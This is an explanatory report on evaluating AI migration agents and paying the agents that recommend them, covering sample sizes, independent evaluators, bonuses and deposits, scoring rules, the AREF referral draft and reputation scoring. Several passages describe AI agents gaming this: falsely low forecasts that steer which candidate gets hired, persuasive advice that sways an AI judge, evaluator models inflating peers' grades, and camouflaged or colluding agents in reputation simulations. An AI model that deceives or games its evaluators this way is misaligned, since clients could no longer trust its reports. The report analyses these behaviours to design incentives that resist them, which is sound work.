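The simplest way to find the cause of a failure is often to give the same task to other agents with the same instructions and tools. Three strong agents that each normally succeed 90% of the time would all fail by chance only one time in a thousand, if their errors are independent. If all three do fail, the cause is much more likely to be the instructions, the tools or the task itself. The three extra attempts take little time and compute for a script, but a lot for a whole migration.

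Before the job, the company and the vendor should also agree on which outside events cancel a result and which log entries would prove that those events happened. Otherwise the vendor can blame any failure on an outage.

### How many results are enough

Suppose the vendor claims that its agent gets 90% of scripts right at first delivery, and the company would not want it at 80%. The company sets a pass mark that an 80% agent reaches only 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and a 90% agent reaches 90% of the time (90% power). The number of independent tasks it needs is

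n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 1.282 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 109

The square roots measure how much a single result varies at each success rate. The figures 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 90% in the test. The bottom of the fraction is the gap between the two rates, and since the formula squares it, small gaps require a lot of data:

| Telling a 90% success rate from | Tasks needed |
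|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 70% | 33 |
| 80% | 109 |
| 85% | 378 |

This is why twenty scripts were enough to separate strong agents from weak ones in the test with known candidates. Comparing two agents takes more data than comparing one with a fixed standard, because both rates are uncertain. If one agent's rate is 90% and the other's is 80%, the company needs about 217 tasks from each.

The formula assumes independent results, but scripts in one migration share a database, a set of instructions and often the same mistakes, so one misread date format can break forty of them. If results within a migration have a correlation of ρ, then m scripts give about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, a migration with 200 scripts is equivalent to about 18 independent scripts, and the company would need six such migrations to reach 109.

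Measuring rare, severe failures takes even more data. If an agent causes a severe failure in 1% of tasks, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. The company needs about 300 independent tasks without a severe failure to rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. With 200, it could rule out only rates above about 1.5%. If one severe failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 470.

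Five referrals are too few to show whether a recommender is skilled. In the running example, 84% of a good recommender's referrals succeed, compared with 74% for one that guesses. All five succeed 42% of the time for the good recommender and 22% of the time for the guesser, so a perfect record is only 1.9 times as likely from the good one. A single failure is also weak evidence, because the good recommender will have at least one failure in five referrals 58% of the time. Telling the two apart from job outcomes alone would take about 140 referrals.

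The company can learn more from the same five referrals by measuring each candidate closely. Suppose it uses the script results, and a few extra trials where needed, to establish which of the five candidates are strong. A good recommender picks a strong candidate 86% of the time and a guesser 60% of the time, so all five will be strong in 46% of cases for the good recommender and 8% for the guesser. Five strong candidates are therefore about 6 times as likely to come from a good recommender as from a guesser, and telling the two apart now takes about 24 referrals instead of 140. Five referrals are still too few to justify a large bonus or a firm reputation, and the test on forty known candidates remains better evidence of the recommender's ability.

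### Keep the evaluator independent of the vendor

If software can compare the figures, it matters little who runs the comparison. But judging some work takes expertise, and the obvious judges all have a stake in the result. The vendor and the recommender gain from a pass, and the company gains from a fail if it owes a bonus only for success. Whether an outside evaluator solves this problem depends largely on who chooses and pays the evaluator.

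*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Since about 44% of the independent readings were over the limit, auditors were hiding roughly two-thirds of the violations.

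An evaluator that hid failures at that rate would make a weak migration agent appear to succeed 82.5% of the time instead of 50%, and a strong one 96.5% instead of 90%. The company would need about 38 tasks instead of 10 to tell them apart. It would also have little reason to pay for a good recommender, because that recommender's referrals would appear to succeed 94% of the time, and a guesser's 91%.

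The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years. In the half that the researchers selected at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
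- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

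Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because re-checks do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired, and higher pay does little if auditors can pass some of it back to the plant. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but this comparison was not randomised. The researchers also warn that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

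Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied random assignment without the other parts. An Italian reform assigned municipal auditors at random instead of letting mayors choose them. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Municipalities' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, with larger effects where mayors had probably held more influence over their auditors. Random assignment can therefore help by itself, although the reform also brought in many new auditors, who account for part of the effect. The gains were also larger with more expert auditors, which suggests that an independent evaluator still has to know the work.

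These results come from people and firms, so we have to infer how they apply to AI evaluators. Random assignment can also work for AI evaluators if the company or the marketplace chooses from a pool of evaluators that have already shown they can judge migrations. The pool must also be varied, because choosing at random among ten evaluators that run the same model with the same prompt makes no difference. Chishti and colleagues also recommend assigning verifiers at random, cross-checking their verdicts and tracking how reliable each has been.

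Payment from a central pool carries over less completely. The money goes to the evaluator's operator, who chooses the model and the token budget, and a flat fee alone gives that operator a reason to run the cheapest model available. Central payment also doesn't remove biases unrelated to money, since some models inflated their peers' grades without any payment, so the company still has to hide the vendor's name from the evaluator.

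Of the measures used in Gujarat, re-checks transfer best to AI agents, because a second evaluator can examine exactly the same scripts, whereas pollution could change between the audit and the repeat visit. The second evaluator should use a different model or method, or it may repeat the first one's mistakes. The company can also mix in cases whose correct verdict it already knows. METR's researchers did this by including patches known to be good among those they gave their human reviewers, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*.

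With a 20% re-check rate, an evaluator has a one-in-five chance of being re-checked on a single false verdict and an 89% chance of being re-checked on at least one of ten. To deter a single false verdict, the penalty must therefore be more than five times the evaluator's gain, even if every re-check is accurate. If a recommender has only five referrals, a 20% rate would leave all five unchecked about a third of the time, so the company should re-check every one.

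## Pay for recommendations with bonuses and deposits

Once the company can measure how well the vendor's agent did the migration, it can make the recommender's pay depend on the result. Most of the relevant work is economic theory about expert advisers in general, with a little evidence from simulated markets of AI agents.

### Four ways to pay a recommender

The company could pay a fee for each referral, a fee for each candidate it hires, or a success bonus for each candidate that completes the job. It could also combine a success bonus with a deposit, which the recommender gets back if the candidate succeeds and loses if it fails. Suppose the fee or bonus is 10 and the deposit is 40, in units of $100.

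The recommender judges 100 candidates. As before, it approves 56, of which 84% would succeed, and rejects 44, of which 61% would succeed. If the company hires everyone the recommender names, each for a separate migration, the recommender can expect to earn these totals:

| Payment scheme | Names all 100 candidates | Names only the 56 it approves |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of 10 per referral | 1,000 | 560 |
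| Fee of 10 on hiring | 1,000 | 560 |
| Success bonus of 10 | 740 | 472 |
| Success bonus of 10 and deposit of 40 | −300 | 120 |

Without a deposit, the recommender always earns more by naming every candidate. A success bonus pays more for good candidates than for bad ones, but naming a rejected candidate is free and still brings in 6.1 on average. An honest recommender would give up 268, more than a third of what it could earn.

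A fee paid on hiring differs from a fee per referral only when the company rejects some candidates. If the company gives each candidate a trial script first, the fee works like a bonus for passing the trial. The fee rewards the recommender for whatever the company can check before hiring. It also rewards overselling, because the recommender keeps the fee however the job turns out.

A success bonus can work without a deposit if referrals are scarce. If the company accepts only one name per job, a recommender that names a candidate it has rejected earns 6.1 and gives up the chance to earn 8.4 by naming one it has approved. The recommender may still not investigate, though. Naming an unexamined candidate earns 7.4, and finding one it approves takes about 1.8 examinations, so investigating pays only if each examination costs less than about 0.6. Scarcity also doesn't help when the recommender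 has no good candidate, because naming a rejected one earns 6.1 and naming no one earns nothing.

### The vouching threshold

Suppose the recommender thinks a candidate will succeed with probability p. If it vouches, it gains the bonus b with probability p and loses the deposit d with probability 1 − p, so its expected profit is

p × b − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only if

p > d / (b + d)

With a bonus of 10 and a deposit of 40, the threshold is 40/50, or 80%. After a favourable judgement the recommender estimates 84%, and vouching earns it about 2.1 on average. After an unfavourable judgement it estimates 61%, and vouching loses it about 9.6 on average. Vouching for a candidate it hasn't examined loses it 3 on average. The recommender therefore does best by vouching only for candidates it approves, unless someone offers it a side payment of more than 9.6. Deterring such payments takes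 a larger deposit.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of deposit to bonus. A ratio of 4 gives a threshold of 80%, 9 gives 90% and 19 gives 95%. The company can set the ratio to match the lowest success rate it would accept for a task. For example, it might ask for a deposit of 40 on internal dashboards and 90 on the tax report.

A deposit also makes honest recommendations cheaper for the company. Each approved candidate costs it 8.4 on average with a bonus alone, but only 2.1 if it also keeps the deposits that recommenders lose. A favourable judgement raises the chance of success by about ten percentage points. With the deposit, it is worth buying for any migration worth more than about $2,100, and without the deposit the threshold is about $8,200. But a company that keeps lost deposits is 50 better off whenever it declares a failure, so it should leave the verdict to an independent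 evaluator or send lost deposits elsewhere, such as to a fund that pays for re-checks.

Someone also has to hold the money, and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an escrow for deposits from agent providers. The provider writes its promise as a rule that software can check against a log of the agent's actions, such as "email only this address", and funds a reserve before anyone uses the agent. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge and puts up a bond. A verifier checks the log, and the escrow pays valid claims from the reserve. A recommender's deposit could work the same way, but a log rarely shows whether a migration succeeded as clearly as it shows where an email went.

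The recommender responds to the recorded success rate, which may differ from the true one. If the evaluator hid failures as often as the auditors in Gujarat did, rejected candidates would appear to succeed 86% of the time, and the recommender would earn about 3.2 by vouching for one.

The recommender's own report can distort the record too. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, uses the example of a marketplace where providers advise a buyer on a system migration. If a single language model reads the advice, picks the provider, judges the work and assigns the payments, persuasive advice can raise its author's own grade. Honest advice is the adviser's best choice if

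γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is what an adviser would lose by misreporting if it had no influence on its own grade, and D is the most it could gain outside the scheme by swaying the buyer's decision. L is the most its pay can change if the verdict changes, and ε is how far its report can shift the probability of each verdict.

Larger payments raise γ and L together, so they can outweigh an outside interest in the decision but can't make up for an evaluator that the recommender can influence. Multiplying both the bonus and the deposit by ten leaves the threshold at 80%, so a recommender that can persuade the evaluator to pass 81% of its rejected candidates would still profit from vouching for them. The company should therefore keep the recommender's report away from the evaluator, which can work from hidden tests, execution logs and later audits.

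There is only limited experimental evidence that AI agents respond to such incentives. In the simulated labour market of Chiu and colleagues, workers invested more in training over time when their pay depended on quality than when they received a flat fee. The size of the effect varied with how noisy and persistent the reputation system was, and these agents were doing jobs rather than recommending others. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) warns that a language model is sensitive to its prompt and may not choose its most profitable option, so a penalty designed for a perfectly rational seller may not change its behaviour. Malenfant's game showed that models also differ in how closely they follow payoffs. The company can find out how its recommender responds by adding the payment terms to the prompt and repeating the test with known candidates.

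### Pay enough for an investigation

An honest recommender may still have to spend money to form its judgement. Before it investigates, it has a 56% chance of approving the candidate and earning 2.14, so an investigation is worth 0.56 × 2.14, or about 1.2. If it doesn't investigate, it won't vouch and earns nothing. Investigating is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than about 1.2, or $120. The partner firm's agent can easily stay under that limit because it already knows the vendor's agent, but a recommender that would have to run its own trials may not.

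The company can raise this limit by increasing both payments. With a bonus of 20 and a deposit of 80, the threshold is still 80% but an investigation is worth 2.4. It can also keep the bonus at 10 and change the deposit:

| Deposit | Vouching threshold | What the recommender does if it hasn't investigated | Value of investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Vouches for everyone | 0 |
| 20 | 67% | Vouches for everyone | 0.8 |
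| 28.5 | 74% | Gains nothing either way | 2.2 |
| 40 | 80% | Does not vouch | 1.2 |
| 60 | 86% | Does not vouch | 0 |

An investigation is most valuable when the threshold equals the success rate of a random candidate, because the recommender is then least sure whether to vouch. Vouching blindly is profitable if the deposit is small, while a deposit of 60 makes vouching too risky even for an approved candidate. A deposit of 40 somewhat weakens the incentive to investigate, but it leaves a margin of safety against blind vouching in case an uninformed recommender slightly overestimates the average candidate.

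The company usually won't know what an investigation costs the recommender. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a principal that never learns what information its experts can obtain or how much they spend on it. They look for the payment scheme with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the principal's result and the best it could have achieved with full knowledge.

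### Ask for a probability

A vouch tells the company only that the recommender's estimate is above the threshold. If the company wants the estimate itself, it can use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by stating its true probability. One example is the quadratic rule

payment = 10 × [1 − (y − r)²]

where r is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the candidate succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability is p, the expected payment is

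10 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals p. A recommender that believes a candidate will succeed 84% of the time expects 8.66 if it reports 84%, 8.53 if it reports 95% and 8.40 if it reports 100%.

This works well for forecasting the weather, which a forecaster can't change. A recommender's forecasts help decide which candidate the company hires, and the company sees only how that candidate performs. The term p(1 − p) is then a problem because it makes the payment larger when the outcome is more predictable, even if the predictable outcome is failure.

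Suppose the company has to hire one of two candidates and picks the one with the higher forecast. The better candidate would succeed 61% of the time, and the other, which is nearly broken, would succeed 10% of the time. If the recommender reports both numbers honestly, the company hires the better candidate and the recommender expects to earn 7.6. If it reports 5% for the better candidate and 10% for the broken one, the company hires the broken one and the recommender expects to earn 9.1. Nobody will discover the false forecast, because the better candidate never does the job.

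*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that paying only for improvements on an earlier forecast doesn't solve this. In its example, the existing forecasts give solar energy a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks the figure for solar should be one-third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns zero because it hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert reports one-third for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

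### Hire at random, or test everyone

Chen, Kash and colleagues also characterise the rules that do reward accurate forecasts for every option. In a market with several experts, the principal must give every option some chance of being chosen, even options it believes are bad. With a single expert, there are rare exceptions. A simple way to construct such a rule is to divide the score from an ordinary proper scoring rule by the probability with which the principal chose that option. If the company hires a candidate 5% of the time, it multiplies the score for that candidate's forecast by 20. The larger score offsets the lower chance that the forecast is scored, so the recommender expects the same pay as if every candidate had done the job.

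Suppose the company hires the 84% candidate with probability 0.95 and the 61% candidate with probability 0.05. On average, it loses 0.05 × 23, or about 1.2 percentage points of success, which is more than a tenth of what the recommendation was worth. Cutting the 61% candidate's probability to 1% reduces the loss to about 0.2 points, but a score of 10 on that candidate then becomes a payment of 1,000, or $100,000. The company must also hire the worse candidate when the random draw selects them, and Chen, Kash and colleagues acknowledge that this threat may not be credible.

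Their result assumes that experts are risk-neutral (they care only about average earnings), already have their information, and don't care which option the principal chooses. At least one of these assumptions fails when a recommender faces a small chance of a huge payment, has to pay for its investigation, or owns part of the vendor.

Randomising can do much less harm with software agents, because the company can split a migration. It could give 190 scripts to the preferred agent and a random 10 to the other one. If their success rates on scripts are the same 84% and 61%, this produces about 2.3 extra bad conversions, which the company can redo. Splitting also tests both forecasts every time, so the company can use the ordinary quadratic rule without dividing by anything. The forecasts would have to be about individual scripts, and splitting doesn't work for a job that must go to a single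 agent, such as redesigning the database.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) offers another way to avoid randomising. Several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, where one gains only what the others lose. If one misreports to steer the principal towards a predictable option, another can profit by correcting it. This works only if a rival knows enough to make the correction, and it gives no protection if the forecasters coordinate.

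### Sell shares in the result

The company can avoid the problem by asking for one recommendation and giving the recommender a stake in the outcome. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that a single expert who receives a percentage of the profit will recommend the option with the highest expected profit, so the principal can always follow the advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a payment rule makes honesty the expert's best choice only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. They assume that the principal follows the recommendation and that the expert cares only about its expected payment.

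The bonus and deposit fit this description because the recommender in effect buys 50 shares for 0.80 each, and each share pays 1 if the migration succeeds. The shares cost 40 in total and pay 50 on success, so the recommender gains 10 if the migration succeeds and loses 40 if it fails.

The company can sell the recommender shares that each pay 1 if the candidate succeeds, raise the price with each sale, and infer the recommender's estimate from how many it buys. Suppose the price starts at 0.74, the success rate of a random candidate, and rises by 0.005 with each share. A recommender that estimates 84% will keep buying until the price reaches 0.84. It buys about 20 shares for a total of 15.8, so it gains 4.2 if the candidate succeeds and loses 15.8 if the candidate fails. A recommender with only the broken agent to offer would buy nothing, whereas the quadratic rule would have paid it 9.1.

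Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that the principal can use such a scheme to reward an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of its expected value, but not honest reports of any other detail about the outcome. If the only possible outcomes are success and failure, the expected value is enough, because it determines the probability of success. If the agent might also delete the old tax records, the company can make each share pay much less when that happens, which discourages the recommender from naming a dangerous candidate. It can't also pay the recommender for stating the exact chance of deletion, because the recommender would then favour candidates whose behaviour is easy to predict.

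With several experts, no expert may profit from the project's failure. The company therefore cannot pay for warnings by rewarding a recommender when candidates fail. Unfavourable judgements are useful to the company, but this payment would give the recommender an incentive to get bad candidates hired.

A rule that rewards accurate estimates across the whole range also pays recommenders that know nothing useful. If the share price started at 0.60, a recommender that hadn't examined any candidates could buy 28 shares knowing only the 74% average, and expect a profit of about 2. Starting the price at 0.74 avoids this, but then the company can't distinguish a recommender that estimates 61% from one with no information.

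All these schemes assume that the recommender has no other interest in the choice. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) designs rules for experts that do have such an interest. The principal compensates the expert for what it loses when the decision goes against its interest. His model requires that the principal's decision not affect the outcome being forecast, but the choice of migration agent clearly does affect the outcome. The principal also needs some idea of how large the expert's interest is, and a recommender with a secret side payment won't disclose that.

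### What the AREF draft rewards

The Agent Referral and Escrow Framework (AREF), by Stone, is a concrete example of a payment scheme for agent referrals. It is an internet draft dated 4 September 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Stone, from the company SwarmSync.AI, submitted it as an individual. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which expires in March 2027.

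Under AREF, a referrer brings a new agent to a marketplace and earns a commission on that agent's later jobs, by default for 24 months. A buyer's payment for each job goes into escrow. The platform releases it to the worker when the buyer confirms completion or when a timer runs out, and refunds the buyer if the task fails or somebody cancels it. The referrer receives its commission only on release. Its rate depends on how many active agents it has recruited and how much they have generated in platform fees over the past 90 days:

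| Tier | Active recruited agents | Platform fees in 90 days | Share of platform fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 1–2 | Under $2,500 | 20% |
| Builder | 3–7 | $2,500–9,999 | 25% |
| Captain | 8–20 | $10,000–49,999 | 30% |
| Architect | 21 or more | $50,000 or more | 35% |

Referrers may also earn a small share of the transaction itself, up to $10 each time.

AREF therefore pays a success bonus without requiring a deposit, and it counts a job as a success when the escrow releases the money. If a platform charges a 10% fee on a $5,000 migration, a Scout earns $100 on release and loses nothing on a refund. Its expected commission is about $84 for an agent it believes in and $61 for one it would reject, so it earns the most by recruiting both. Paying on release is still better than paying on registration, because a referrer then earns nothing from agents that never complete a job.

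The timer further weakens the link to performance. If the company is slow to check the work, or the tax script won't run until the end of the quarter, the referrer collects its commission on a failed migration and keeps it even after the failure appears, because release is final.

The tiers reward volume. A referrer with 20 active agents and $50,000 in fees can reach the top rate by adding one more active agent, even a poor one. Moving from 30% to 35% is worth $2,500 on those fees. A high success rate raises the referrer's rate only indirectly, by increasing the number of jobs that end in release.

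Referrers may not need to judge the workers they refer. Agents can include a referral code in their ordinary responses, and an orchestrator that reads the code may automatically register a new worker under that referrer. The only rule against self-referral is that the referrer can't be the same party as the worker named in the escrow. The platform checks registered identities, so an operator with two accounts could use one to refer the other.

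AREF does solve some practical problems. A signed record shows who referred whom, and the referrer's identity goes into the escrow when the job begins, so nobody can claim credit afterwards. A marketplace could keep those parts and add a deposit, a real performance check and a longer wait before payment. Percival Labs proposes much harsher terms for confirmed distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Anyone who vouched for the offender would lose some reputation and 25–100% of the stake, depending on severity. These terms penalise serious misconduct, but they wouldn't make a recommender pay for an ordinary failed migration.

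### Where deposits cause problems

A deposit excludes recommenders that have good information but no money. The company could shrink both payments. A bonus of 1 and a deposit of 4 would keep the threshold at 80%, but an investigation would then be worth only 0.12. The company could also withhold a new recommender's bonuses until they add up to a deposit. At 8.4 per approved candidate, that would take about five referrals. Until then, the company would have to accept only one name per job, because the recommender has little to lose at first.

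Other kinds of stake could replace cash. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests bonds of computing time, public audit records and rewards held in escrow, but leaves the detailed design for later. In *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026), endorsers stake their reputation on the agents they endorse. The recommender's operator could also provide the deposit, which makes sense because the operator chooses the model and pays for any investigation.

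Late failures force the company to choose between holding the deposit too briefly and holding it too long. Suppose it returns the deposit after 30 days, and half of all failures appear later. A rejected candidate would seem to succeed just over 80% of the time, so the recommender would no longer lose money by vouching for it. If the company holds the deposit for three months, and the recommender's capital costs 10% a year, tying up the 40 costs the recommender 1.0. That is nearly half of the 2.1 it expects to earn from an approved candidate, and the value of an investigation falls from 1.2 to about 0.6. Holding the deposit for a year costs 4.0, so the recommender would decline to vouch even for candidates it approves. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes the same trade-off for deposits by working agents, where a larger deposit discourages misconduct but makes honest work more expensive.

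The company can shorten the wait by running the quarterly scripts on old data, as it would to measure the candidate. If that isn't possible, it could return most of the deposit after the early checks and hold the rest. It would also reduce the bonus so that the amounts still at risk have the right ratio.

Risk also discourages honest recommenders. A recommender that vouches for all 56 candidates it approves earns 120 on average, but it will lose money about one time in six through bad luck. A large operator can absorb such a loss, but a small one might vouch only when it is far more confident than the threshold requires.

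Finally, the deposit discourages recommenders whose information is useful but weak from speaking. A recommender that is right about candidates 65% of the time, instead of 80%, can raise the company's chance of success from 74% to 79%. With a threshold of 80%, it would expect to lose about 0.3 on each candidate it approves, so it says nothing and the company loses that gain. Selling shares at a rising price works better here. The same recommender would buy about 11 shares, risk 8 or 9 instead of 40, and expect a small profit. The company would learn from the size of the purchase that the recommendation is mild.

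## Build a reputation for the recommender

A reputation can partly replace a deposit, because a recommender with a good record earns money from future clients and loses those earnings if the record goes bad. The next client can also use the record to judge how far to rely on the recommender's word. Researchers have tested one such system for AI agents, mostly in simulation, but the expectation that a reputation will keep a recommender honest still rests on economic theory.

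### Keep a separate record for recommendations

An agent that does migrations well may judge other agents poorly, as the orchestrators in DecisionBench did when they knew only the agents' names. The partner firm's agent should therefore have two records, one for the migrations it has done and one for the agents it has recommended. If a marketplace merges them into one score, an agent can earn a high score on easy jobs and then use it to sell a false recommendation.

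*Two Social Concepts in Virtual Communities* (2021) describes a trust model in which each agent stores its direct experiences separately from its experience of recommenders and labels both by context, such as the type of task. The recommender records also include an adjustment that the agent applies to each recommender's later advice, so a recommender that always overpraises by the same amount can still be useful.

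### Calculate the score

A common way to score a record is to treat the unknown success rate as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate from 0 to 100% is. Before the first referral, the curve is flat and every rate is equally plausible (a uniform prior). After some referrals, the estimate is

(successes + 1) / (referrals + 2)

A recommender with 9 successes in 10 referrals has an estimated success rate of 10/12, or 83%. One with 90 in 100 has an estimate of 91/102, or 89%. The raw rate is 90% for both, but the longer record leaves much less doubt. The chance that the true rate is below 80% is 32% for the first recommender and less than 1% for the second.

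The formula needs a correction before the company can use it for referrals. A recommender with no record gets 50%, although a randomly chosen candidate would succeed 74% of the time. The formula also ignores how hard the jobs were. A baseline like the one in Chiu and colleagues' simulated gig market can fix both problems. The company takes b, the success rate of a random candidate on that kind of job, and scores each referral as

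s = ½ + (y − b)/2

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It then adds up these scores instead of counting successes. The result no longer estimates a success rate, but 50% now means "no better than a random pick", which is a sensible starting point for a newcomer. The correction can reverse a ranking:

| Recommender | Record | Random candidates succeed | Plain estimate | Adjusted score |
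|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 dashboard jobs | 95% | 83% | 48% |
| B | 7 of 10 tax-report jobs | 50% | 67% | 58% |

Recommender A did slightly worse than a random pick would have, and B did better, but ten referrals each are too few to be conclusive.

### Let old results fade

A recommender's operator may replace its model, and the candidates it knows will change too, so old results should gradually count for less. Cairn, a public rating service described by Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, builds this into the Beta model. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it. Afterwards it submits a score s from 0 to 1, with a weight w for the strength of the evidence (1 for direct use, 0.5 for inspection alone). Cairn keeps two running totals, α for good results and β for bad ones. Both start at 1, and each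 new rating updates them:

α ← 1 + (α − 1) × 2^(−t/h) + w × s

β ← 1 + (β − 1) × 2^(−t/h) + w × (1 − s)

Here t is the time since the last update and h is the half-life, which Cairn sets at three days. The estimate is μ = α/(α + β), and the amount of evidence still in force is n = α + β − 2. Cairn then pulls the estimate towards 50% when evidence is thin:

score = c × μ + (1 − c) × ½, where c = n/(n + 3)

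Nine good ratings out of ten, all fresh, give a score of 76%, and 90 out of 100 give 88%. A single rating of zero lowers an unrated agent's score only from 50% to 46%, so one malicious or mistaken client can't do much damage.

Bad records fade as well as good ones. Ten straight failures produce a score of 18%, but if no further ratings arrive, the score rises to 44% in nine days. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, instead scales both totals down together, so an inactive agent keeps the same estimate with less evidence behind it. That seems better for recommenders, because months without a referral don't show that a bad one has improved.

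A three-day half-life is far too short for referrals, though it may suit a web service that can break overnight. If the partner firm's agent made one referral a month, its record would never hold more than about one referral's worth of evidence. Its confidence c would peak at 0.25, below the 0.3 that Cairn requires by default to include something in its recommendations. With a half-life of a year, the record would build up to about 18 referrals' worth.

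### What happens when raters lie

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring in simulations where agents choose a peer, use it and rate it. Some of the simulated agents do bad work but rate others truthfully. These include "persistent liars", which always give wrong answers, and "camouflaged" agents, which answer correctly for a while and then always wrongly. Other agents falsify their ratings. Slanderers give every peer a zero, and colluders give full marks to their own group and zeros to everyone else. Persistent liars give reliable ratings despite their useless work, which is another reason to keep an agent's record as a rater separate from its record as a worker.

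When raters were honest, agents that answered correctly only some of the time ended up with scores within about two percentage points of their true accuracy, on average. Cairn detected 95% of camouflaged agents during the simulated period and caught the rest in longer runs. But some of these agents went through a cycle. After Cairn flagged them, other agents mostly stopped using them, their bad ratings faded, and they got new business until Cairn flagged them again.

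False ratings did little harm while honest raters were in the majority. As slanderers approached half the population, Cairn began to flag nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy, and its ability to detect colluders collapsed in the same way. A recommender's record should therefore be based on the independent evaluator's results, with other agents' opinions as a supplement at most.

How agents used the scores mattered just as much. Detection is measured here by F1, which combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that are correct:

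| How agents chose a peer | Detection of liars (F1) |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to score | 0.94 |
| Only from peers above a cut-off | 0.07 |

The cut-off performed so badly because it stopped agents from using low-scoring peers, so those peers got no new ratings to confirm or correct their scores. A company that stops consulting every recommender below some score will have the same problem. It can avoid this without risking real jobs by occasionally sending those recommenders a fresh set of candidates whose quality the company already knows.

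Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with upvotes (0.03), so a recommender's popularity may indicate little about its judgement. When they searched Cairn's records by describing a task, the right tool or data source appeared in the top five results 72% of the time, but only 34% of the time if most of its ratings were bad. Finding no warning about a recommender in such a search therefore shouldn't reassure a client.

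### When the fear of losing a reputation is enough

An accurate record keeps a recommender honest only if the recommender has more to lose than to gain by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* models this choice. In each round, an agent either works honestly or cheats once and starts again from a worse position. Its reputation has a level F (how good its ratings are) and a maturity M (how much recent evidence supports them). Together they determine v(F, M), the amount of business clients entrust to the agent. The paper's numerical examples use v = √(F × M), where F and M are between 0 and 1. An agent with excellent ratings (F = 0.9) but little recent evidence (M = 0.1) attracts 30% of the maximum business, while one with the same ratings and much more evidence (M = 0.9) attracts 90%.

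An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business, minus the cost of doing good work and of tying up money in any stake. An agent that cheats takes a larger share θ of its current business, but only once. It then forfeits its stake, pays a fixed cost to start again, and continues with little reputation. In the examples, a new identity attracts only 1% of the maximum business.

A better reputation brings more future fees, but it also gives the agent more to steal. If reputations change slowly and there is no stake, the second effect is stronger when

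θ > f / (1 − δ)

where δ, the discount factor, is the value today of earning 1 in the next round. In the paper's baseline, f is 0.06 and θ is 0.7. With δ at 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.2, so a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. With δ at 0.9, it is 0.6, and the agents with the best reputations feel the most temptation. The discount factor partly reflects how often clients arrive, so a recommender with few clients is more likely to be in this position.

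A stake can make temptation fall as reputation grows, instead of rise. With δ at 0.9 and a capital cost of 3% per round, a stake equal to 20% of the business is enough. If capital costs more than 1 − δ per round, a larger stake can increase the temptation for agents with a lot of business, because it also makes honest work less profitable. Even then, under the paper's assumptions and with slow-changing reputations, a larger stake never makes an honest agent start cheating.

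The model also predicts that a larger stake makes honest agents put in less effort, since they earn less from the future business that good work would bring. A higher rating reduces effort too, because there is less left to gain, while a more mature record increases it. The stake result is consistent with the earlier finding that raising the bonus and deposit together makes a recommender more willing to investigate. A recommender loses its deposit whenever the candidate fails, which gives it a reason to be careful, whereas an agent in this model forfeits its stake only if it cheats. A marketplace that uses a stake only to deter cheating should make it just large enough to do so.

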